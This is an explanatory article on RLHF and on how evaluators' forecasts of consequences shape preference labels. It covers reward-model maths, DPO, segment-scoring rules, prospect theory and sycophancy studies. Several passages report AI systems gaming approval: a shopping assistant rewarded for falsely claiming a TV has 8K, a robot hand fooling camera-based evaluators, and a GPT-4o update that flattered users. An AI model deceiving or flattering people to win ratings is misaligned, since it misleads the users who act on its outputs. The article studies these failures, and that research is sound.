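# Learning from human feedback when preferences depend on consequences that are hard to predict

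## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as a tactful email or sound advice. A person, called the evaluator, looks at two outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a second model that predicts which outputs evaluators prefer. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

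The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and companies still use it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals among the final stages of that model's training, and Microsoft AI (2026) describes training its MAI-Thinking-1 model to follow human preference and safety signals. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now use RLHF in those final stages along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. For RLHF, developers often have a language model make the comparisons instead of a person, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how the newest systems balance human and model judgments.

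The training can only be as good as the evaluator's judgments, whoever the evaluator is. Some judgments are easy to get right, but others require the evaluator to predict what will happen when someone acts on the output, and any error in that prediction goes into the training data.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The method took its standard form with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that only continued text, and fine-tuned it to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors then ranked the model's own answers, with each ranking covering between four and nine answers to one prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The rankings covered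 about 33,000 prompts. The next step used only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer from each comparison, without the contractor's reasons or expectations about what would happen next.

The next step fits the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. Nobody ever observes the correct value of that number, so the fitting needs an assumption that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

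P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Here its input is the reward margin, r(A) − r(B). A margin of 0 means that evaluators are equally likely to pick either answer, a margin of 1 means that they pick A about 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change them.

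Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the log loss

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

averaged over all comparisons. If the reward model already puts the winner 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it puts the loser 2 points ahead, the loss is about 2.13. So training raises the reward of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and it pushes hardest where the model has the order wrong. The labels are the only information about quality in this formula. An answer that evaluators chose because they misjudged it raises the reward of similar answers just as much as one they chose for good reasons.

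The last step changes the language model itself. In this role it is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy π, and π_ref the policy as it stood before this step. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization. The reward model has learned mostly from answers close to those of the starting policy, so its scores for very different answers are partly guesswork, and a policy free to wander can find answers that score well and are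 bad.

In this set-up, the policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. What the user later does with the response can affect training only if the evaluator anticipated it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method, DPO, that skips the separate reward model. It relies on the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the ratio of new to old probabilities can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the log loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO is much simpler to run, although Lambert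 reports that reinforcement learning methods still perform better. The choice between them matters less for the problem of forecasting consequences, because both learn from the same labels.

### What an evaluator can read and what an evaluator must foresee

Evaluators can judge some outputs just by reading them. They can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether the tone of a condolence letter is right. People may disagree about tone, but they can form a view without waiting to see what happens.

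Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that in many settings the benefit of an AI system's output depends on its real-world consequences, which come about through the decisions people make after reading it, rather than on the output itself. This applies to purchase advice, medical advice and code that will run for years. Many outputs also have some value that can be judged right away. A reader can judge a program's style and a test can check what it does today, but neither can show how it will cope with five years of changing requirements.

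Early in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Toxic text does harm in a customer chatbot, for example, but it might help someone who is training a toxicity detector. The contractors instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. This change was sensible for measurement, but contractors still had to speculate about possible harms when comparing outputs, and weigh them using their instructions and best judgment.

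To compare two pieces of advice by their consequences, an evaluator has to predict:

- what the user will do after reading the advice;
- how the world will respond to that action;
- how the user will then feel about the result, given the user's own aims.

Each prediction can be wrong even when the others are right. A doctor who evaluates medical answers may know exactly what a drug does and still be wrong about whether the patient will finish the course. The last prediction is difficult because the evaluator is usually not the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the users' prompts and could misread what a user wanted.

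### The 8K television

An example adapted from the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues shows how a forecast can go wrong. A buyer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the sets on offer has it. Only the shopping assistant can see the specifications. In reply A, the assistant tells the buyer that no set has 8K, and the buyer buys nothing. In reply B, the assistant falsely claims that one does, and the buyer buys it.

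Liang and colleagues score such cases by what the buyer ends up with. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a set that meets the requirement scores above 0 and at most 1, depending on whether the buyer could have paid less. These scores represent true utility, which is how well the outcome serves the buyer's own aims, regardless of the rating the buyer gave. Reply A has a true utility of 0, and reply B has a true utility of −1.

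Suppose an evaluator who knows only what the buyer knows compares the replies as soon as the conversation ends. Reply A is disappointing and scores 0. Reply B appears to solve the problem, so an evaluator who believes it expects a positive score. The dataset therefore records B as the winner, and the log loss pushes B's reward above A's.

This evaluator is right that the buyer wants 8K and that a set with 8K would be better than no set. The only mistake is in the forecast, and it comes from a claim in the output being evaluated, not from carelessness.

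A judgment made at this point, before anyone knows the consequences, is foresight feedback. Hindsight feedback comes after the evaluator has seen the consequences, either real or simulated by a model. After checking the television's resolution, the buyer would presumably prefer reply A. Hindsight feedback can also be wrong, since a buyer who never checks may stay happy with the television for years. It therefore helps to keep true utility separate from any rating.

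### Random and systematic error

Evaluators also make mistakes unrelated to predicting consequences, because they get tired, misread a line or click the wrong button. A random labelling error is a wrong label whose direction is unrelated to the content of the outputs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in 2017 by assuming that the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the assumption implies that about one label in twenty is wrong even for the clearest pairs.

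The television label is instead a systematic forecasting error, meaning that evaluators misjudge consequences in the same direction for a recognisable kind of output. Evaluators who cannot check specifications will tend to favour false assurances over disappointing truths, whether the product is a television, a laptop or a refrigerator. Random errors mostly make the learned reward less precise, but a systematic error looks the same in the data as a preference. From the comparisons alone, a reward model cannot distinguish people who want 8K and believed the assistant from people who simply enjoy hearing that a set has 8K.

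Evaluators can agree with one another and all be wrong. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. The agreement rate gives some idea of how much carelessness and difference of taste the labels contain, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the evaluators share, as when they all believe a false reply.

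### The early assumption that judging is easier than doing

RLHF grew out of the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues listed teaching such behaviour first among their aims, and they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. People compared video clips one to two seconds long, and contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Such a judgment requires very little forecasting, because the clip shows whether the robot turned over.

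A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the idea explicit by assuming that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." They made an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, but thought the assumption would hold even there if the user also asked for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

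Leike and colleagues' assumption is about evaluating outcomes. They had in mind an agent that acts in an environment and a user who looks at the results, whereas InstructGPT's contractors evaluated answers that nobody had yet acted on. Someone who watches a backflip sees nearly all of its outcome, but someone who reads advice may see little of what following it would lead to. The argument that evaluation is easy therefore does not automatically apply to advice.

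In the November 2026 revision of the book, Lambert still gives as a core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This may well be true of shopping advice, but people can still misjudge answers when they can't see the decisive fact, as in the television example.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) survey known problems with RLHF and sort them by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also separate tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which call for a different method or other safeguards, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp.

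Casper and colleagues class simple mistakes from lack of time or attention as tractable, along with mistakes from missing information. In their example of missing information, people evaluating a robotic hand saw only a flat image of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked alike on the screen. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult tasks badly even with full information. In one experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also consider it fundamental that outputs can mislead evaluators, since training on approval lets a model exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate highly.

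The television example falls under two of these entries, because the evaluator lacks the specifications and reply B is misleading. It is an easy case, since giving the evaluator a specification sheet would correct the label. No such sheet exists for a treatment whose side effects appear next year, or for software that will fail when its traffic doubles. In those cases, the correct label depends on a future outcome that the evaluator has to estimate or wait for.

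## How expected consequences enter a comparison

In the television example, the evaluator's choice combined what the buyer wanted with what the evaluator thought would happen next. The Bradley–Terry formula has only one number for each option, so that number reflects both. A learning algorithm can't separate the two without an assumption about how people combine them. Researchers have developed such assumptions mostly for robots and simple games, where behaviour divides into steps and an evaluator sees a few steps and has to imagine the rest.

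*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. If only the events in each clip count, the first car did better, because it hasn't hit anything. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second. A preference between two stretches of behaviour therefore seems to reflect both what happened in them and what people expect to happen afterwards.

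### Three scoring rules

A segment is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, ending in state s_T. Each action earns a reward r(s, a), which represents what the person wants. A scoring rule assigns one number to the whole segment, and the difference between two segments' scores replaces the reward margin in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Partial return adds up the rewards inside the segment and leaves out everything afterwards:

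Σ r(s_t, a_t)

Christiano and colleagues popularised this rule in 2017, and most later work has kept it.

Cumulative advantage, which Knox and colleagues proposed, compares each action with the best one available:

Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)]

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if every action is the best possible. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the next action is a and every later action is the best possible. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the sum over a segment measures how much expected reward was lost by not choosing the best actions. Knox and colleagues use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it regret. Because the rule uses expected totals, a gamble gets the same score whether or not it succeeds.

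Bootstrapped return adds a guess about the future to the partial return:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

V has no star because it is the evaluator's own estimate of what will follow the final state, and it may be badly wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue for this rule in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

The last two rules, bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage, are similar when actions have predictable results. Most of the terms in the cumulative advantage then cancel, leaving Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_T) − V*(s₀). If two segments start in the same state, V*(s₀) also cancels when they are compared. The remaining difference is that cumulative advantage uses the correct value of the final state, while bootstrapped return uses the value the evaluator believes it has.

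### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot on a grid. The evaluator wants it to reach a treasure quickly, so each step has a small penalty. Segment A moves left and has a partial return of −1. Segment B has a partial return of −2. An evaluator who compared only partial returns would tend to prefer A. But an evaluator who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B, which makes progress towards the treasure. An evaluator who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A.

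Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells with the treasure in the rightmost one. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. The robot starts in the second cell from the left. Segment A takes it one step left, to the edge, and segment B takes it two steps right. From the end of B, the treasure is three steps away, so the evaluator expects a further reward of 10 − 3 = 7. From the end of A, the treasure is six steps away in an ordinary row but only one step away if the row wraps around.

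| Evaluator's belief | Bootstrapped return of A | Bootstrapped return of B | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |

Both evaluators want exactly the same thing. Under partial return, the chance of choosing A would be 73% for either of them.

Now suppose the row does not wrap around, the evaluator believes it does, and the learning algorithm uses a correct model of the grid. The reward the algorithm infers depends on which rule it assumes.

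With cumulative advantage, the algorithm infers a large reward at the left edge. The evaluator's choices imply that moving left from the edge is an excellent action. The algorithm accounts for the fact that this move leaves the robot where it is, and cumulative advantage assumes that the evaluator knows this too, so the choices can only be explained by the evaluator wanting the robot at the edge. A robot trained on this reward goes left and keeps pushing against the wall, which would be the right plan if the world worked as the evaluator imagines.

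With partial return, the algorithm has no term for what happens after a segment, so it attributes evaluators' preferences to the steps themselves. If an evaluator compares one step left with one step right from the starting cell, both steps have a reward of −1, but the evaluator prefers left because it seems to lead to the treasure sooner. The algorithm can fit that choice only by giving the left step a higher reward. What it learns then depends on which pairs people compared. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the worse action appears in a segment whose final state is worth 1 and the better one in a segment whose final state is worth −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of the final state gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so evaluators usually choose the worse action. If the data contain enough such pairs, the algorithm ranks the two actions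 incorrectly, which can happen even if the evaluators' expectations are correct.

With bootstrapped return, the algorithm fits a reward function r and a value function V. V captures the high expectations for the left edge, while r keeps the penalty of 1 per step and the reward for the treasure. Developers can then discard V and give r to a robot with an accurate model of the grid, which will go right. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. A person who often prefers segments where the opponent loses a queen does so only because the loss helps them win, so the learned reward should be for winning.

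The algorithm can distinguish r from V because they enter the score differently. The reward r for a step counts wherever the step occurs in a segment, but V, the reward the evaluator expects to follow a state, counts only if the segment ends in that state. A segment that reaches the left edge and then turns back gets no credit for what the evaluator expects to follow from the edge. Comparing it with segments that end at the edge therefore helps to separate what the evaluator wants from what the evaluator expects to happen next. This separation is easier with pairs of segments that end in the same state, because V cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards for the steps.

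### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if two axioms hold. The first, about goals, requires that some reward function capture the person's preferences over entire futures and gambles between them, so that the person prefers whichever offers more expected total reward. The second, about how the person judges segments, requires a single picture of how things continue, covering both what the robot will do and how the world will respond. The person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that starts with the first to the one that starts with the second, if both continue according to that picture.

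The Alignment Theorem states that, under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V reproduces the person's choices through bootstrapped return, and that in any such pair, r alone ranks entire futures as the person would. The theorem does not require the person's beliefs about the future to be accurate.

This account requires the imagined world to settle eventually into the same pattern wherever it started, so each segment can have only a passing effect. That rules out someone who thinks one action leads to lasting ruin and another to lasting safety, and such cases are among those where foresight matters most. Marklund and Van Roy also define rewards over states that the person can see. The television buyer cannot see the specifications, so that example needs an explicit model of what the evaluator believes about hidden facts.

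The researchers tested the method only on simulated choices. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there, but one of them believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The researchers generated each person's choices between random three-step segments with the same bootstrapped-return formula that the algorithm assumed. The algorithm recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. When the researchers made the task harder by removing all pairs of segments that ended in the same state, the algorithm needed about 15,000 comparisons, a large number for a 25-square grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when every pair ended in the same state, and considerably slower when the researchers multiplied the person's expectations by 2, 4 or 8.

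Marklund and Van Roy use theory to study what happens if people follow some other rule, which the simulation could not show. They ask whether unlimited comparisons would produce a reward that matches the person's goals.

| How people actually choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes cumulative advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
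| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming that people compare segments by bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternative assumptions, but it fails if people judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. They then score each action by what they expect it to lead to, even if the segment shows what happened. Their mistake affects the score of every step, so the algorithm can't confine it to the value function V. Whether an algorithm can separate people's goals from their beliefs therefore depends partly on how people actually choose.

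### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested this with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 map. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either event ends the game. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. A coin adds 1 dollar, and a roadblock subtracts 1. After practice rounds, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments.

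Knox and colleagues dropped 58 of 143 participants for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. Because the researchers had designed the game, they knew the true rewards and could calculate each segment's partial return and regret exactly. They then tested how well each rule predicted choices not used in the fitting.

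Random guessing gives an average log loss of 0.693, compared with 0.620 for partial return and 0.573 for regret. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, about 54% and about 56% for the recorded choice. Regret therefore predicted people's choices better than partial return, but neither rule predicted them well. Knox and colleagues deliberately picked many pairs on which the two rules disagree. This makes the rules easier to tell apart, but the gap might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

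The clearest evidence that people looked ahead came from pairs with the same difference in partial return. Among those pairs, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a flexible rule that gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the rewards along the way and the value of the final state. Scaled so that the largest weight is 1, they can be set beside the weights that each fixed rule implies:

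| Rule | Starting state | Rewards in the segment | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the future almost as much weight as the rewards they could see. Their weight on the starting state was about halfway between those used by regret and bootstrapped return. The flexible rule predicted their choices better than regret did, with a loss of 0.548.

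Knox and colleagues next trained rewards on the human choices and tested how well a van would drive using those rewards. With the full dataset, both regret and partial return led to nearly optimal driving. When they split the data into small batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return. Regret also matched or beat a version of bootstrapped return at every batch size.

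Some of partial return's poor performance had little to do with forecasting. With an early batch of 1,437 preferences, partial return scored −12.7 and regret scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how partial return compares two equally long segments, but it can change the best plan in a game that can end. If each move earns 1 dollar instead of costing 1, the best plan is to avoid the destination forever. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch, including segments that ended early, to help partial return with this problem.

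The study provides good evidence that people consider what comes after a segment. It provides much less evidence about whether their false beliefs can be separated from their goals, because the researchers taught everyone how the game worked and used the true values in every rule. The version of bootstrapped return that did worse than regret therefore differed from the rule Marklund and Van Roy propose, which uses the evaluator's own, possibly mistaken, values. Testing their rule would require people who misunderstand the map in a known way.

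### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most algorithms assume that people don't look ahead, yet they work surprisingly well even if people do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) offers an explanation. When people choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes they choose by partial return learns an approximation of the advantage, Q* − V*, and treats it as the reward.

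With a perfectly learned advantage, this mistake doesn't harm the final behaviour. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so a robot that collects as much of this "reward" as possible takes the best action every time. Training can also be faster, because each action's score already reflects its long-term consequences and the robot doesn't have to discover them.

An imperfectly learned advantage can cause trouble because the best action in some states may score slightly above or below 0. A robot that treats the advantage as a reward will circle forever if it can find a loop with a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to end the task, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grids, comparing such a robot with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed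 differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from the loop totals. Adding examples in which the task has ended and nothing more happens, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The same idea has been applied to language models. Treating each answer as the end of the episode, even though the conversation may continue, looks like an error if the reward model measures only immediate reward. If it measures advantage, the score already accounts for future consequences, so choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct.

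However, the argument assumes that people's expectations are right, and all the preferences in these experiments came from a simulation that used the true values. Suppose an evaluator compares two answers y to the same prompt x by bootstrapped return. The score of each answer is

r(x, y) + V(x, y)

where V is what the evaluator expects to follow from that answer. Each answer is a single step that leads to a final state of its own, since the text itself is different, so r and V always appear together. The comparisons determine the sum, and any split between r and V fits them equally well. In the television example, the reward for reply B is whatever the evaluator liked about the reply itself plus the expected benefit of an 8K set that does not exist. The same goes for DPO.

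### Regret for language models

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) brought regret into the training of language models with a method called RePO. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead.

For each step of an answer, RePO starts from DPO's log ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts a penalty for how far the rest of the answer departs from what the best policy would have written:

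score = α [log(π*(o|q) / π_ref(o|q)) − D(μ ‖ π*)]

Here q is the text so far, o is the next step, α sets the scale and μ is the model that wrote the answer. D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between μ and the best policy π* over the later steps. In practice, Kim and colleagues replace π* with the policy being trained and estimate D from the single continuation in the dataset. When μ is unknown, a variant called RePO_det assumes that the model could have written only the recorded text.

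RePO was compared with several other methods on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The most competitive of these methods was KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad. Its loss is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers, and the other benchmarks measure accuracy in mathematics. All figures are percentages.

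| Benchmark | DPO, 1.7B | KTO, 1.7B | RePO, 1.7B | DPO, 4B | KTO, 4B | RePO, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| AMC23 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 42.5 |
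| Minerva | 16.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

RePO beats DPO in ten of these twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. Against KTO it wins five and loses seven.

These results show that RePO is a good training method, but they hardly test the claim about human judgment. For the general benchmarks, Kim and colleagues trained on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs, with answers from four Qwen models, and used versions of GPT as judges. For mathematics, they used about 69,000 pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, so the labels involved no forecast. KTO does about as well but is based on a different theory of how people judge, which suggests that benchmark scores can't show which theory is right. RePO may do well simply because it takes into account which model wrote each answer.

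In an experiment that comes closer to the claim, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the final answer, from correct solutions. They labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals, reasoning that people prefer complete solutions. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's GSM8K accuracy on the smaller model from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. So RePO seems to have this preference built in. But a program made the labels, and most methods of judging answers would favour a solution that includes the answer.

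RePO's penalty also covers only the rest of the text, which it takes from the model that actually wrote it. The formula omits what a user does after reading the answer, which matters for advice, and any mistaken belief an evaluator has about what the user will do. A direct test would repeat the delivery-game analysis with language and check whether regret predicts people's held-out choices between answers better than DPO's assumption does.

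### When the outcome is a gamble

So far the evaluator's forecast has appeared as a single expected value. Often, though, an action could lead to several outcomes, and people don't always weigh these by their probabilities. The standard assumption is expected utility, which multiplies the utility u of each outcome by its probability p and adds up the results:

Σ p_i · u_i

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The first of the theory's two changes is to measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses counting for more. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 · x^0.88, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

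The other change is to replace probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate rare events. Tung and colleagues use the function

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

and apply it to cumulative probabilities, after ranking the outcomes by value. At γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 8%.

An algorithm can also confuse goals with expectations when people give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose a person avoids a route because of a tiny risk of collision. An algorithm that assumes people maximize expected utility will conclude that the person finds collisions extremely bad, when they may find collisions only moderately bad but give the small chance too much weight.

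Tung and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. For each action the robot could take, they simulated 50 possible results and recorded collisions, distance from pedestrians, progress and two other features. Simulated users then compared actions, some by expected utility and others by prospect theory. When the users followed prospect theory, an algorithm that assumed prospect theory chose better actions than one that assumed expected utility, and it kept improving with more data. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler expected-utility algorithm did better. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave human validation to future work.

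They measured success against the action the simulated user would have chosen, so a robot that overweights rare collisions just as the user does gets a perfect score. This measure is reasonable if the user's caution is part of what the user wants. If the caution is a mistake about how much a 1% chance should matter, the robot should keep the user's dislike of collisions and combine it with the real probabilities. The user's choices alone don't show which is true.

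## How well people foresee the consequences of AI outputs

To tell a bad forecast from an unusual preference, researchers have to compare what people expected when they made a choice with what happened afterward. Psychologists have done this for decades, and several groups have recently used similar methods to study people who use AI.

### Predicting feelings

Psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting". In a 2003 study with Elizabeth Dunn, they followed students at an American university that assigned housing by lottery. The students predicted that their happiness would depend heavily on which house they got. A year later, students in desirable houses were about as happy as those in undesirable ones.

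People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but they overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Psychologists call this the impact bias. It often doesn't change the label in a pairwise comparison. Someone who exaggerates both how happy they would be in a good house and how unhappy they would be in a bad one still prefers the good house, although the reward margin comes out too large. The label can change when the person weighs the exaggerated feeling against something they foresee accurately, such as a higher rent.

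In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and researchers infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens, added up over time. A reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula is a kind of decision utility, because it is inferred only from choices.

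An experiment published by Kahneman and colleagues in 1993 shows how much people's memory of an experience can differ from the experience itself. In one trial, 32 men held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 more seconds of discomfort. People seem to remember such episodes mainly by their worst moment and their end, and to give little weight to how long they lasted.

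These men had already felt both outcomes, so their choice was hindsight feedback, and they still chose more pain. Experienced utility isn't quite the same as true utility, because people also have aims other than feeling good. But the experiment shows that people can misjudge consequences even after living through them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them too much. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

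A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that developers had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision, since the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

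In a test of this kind, most people rate an answer before they have acted on it, so the test collects foresight feedback on a large scale. The episode shows that such feedback can favour a model that its developers soon regret releasing. It is less clear how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no rating figures. OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model behaved, and did not measure what happened to people who followed the model's advice.

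### Experiments with flattering assistants

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both how people rated AI replies and how those replies affected them, in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict taken from an online forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

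Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. They also became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined ones. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who got flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on them.

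Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the reply, so the study doesn't show how many of these people later made up with a friend. Whether a refusal to apologise is a bad result also depends on who was at fault. The forum's verdict gives some guidance on this for the imagined conflicts but not for the real ones, where some participants may have had good reason to stand firm. Every reply either endorsed or criticised the participant, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

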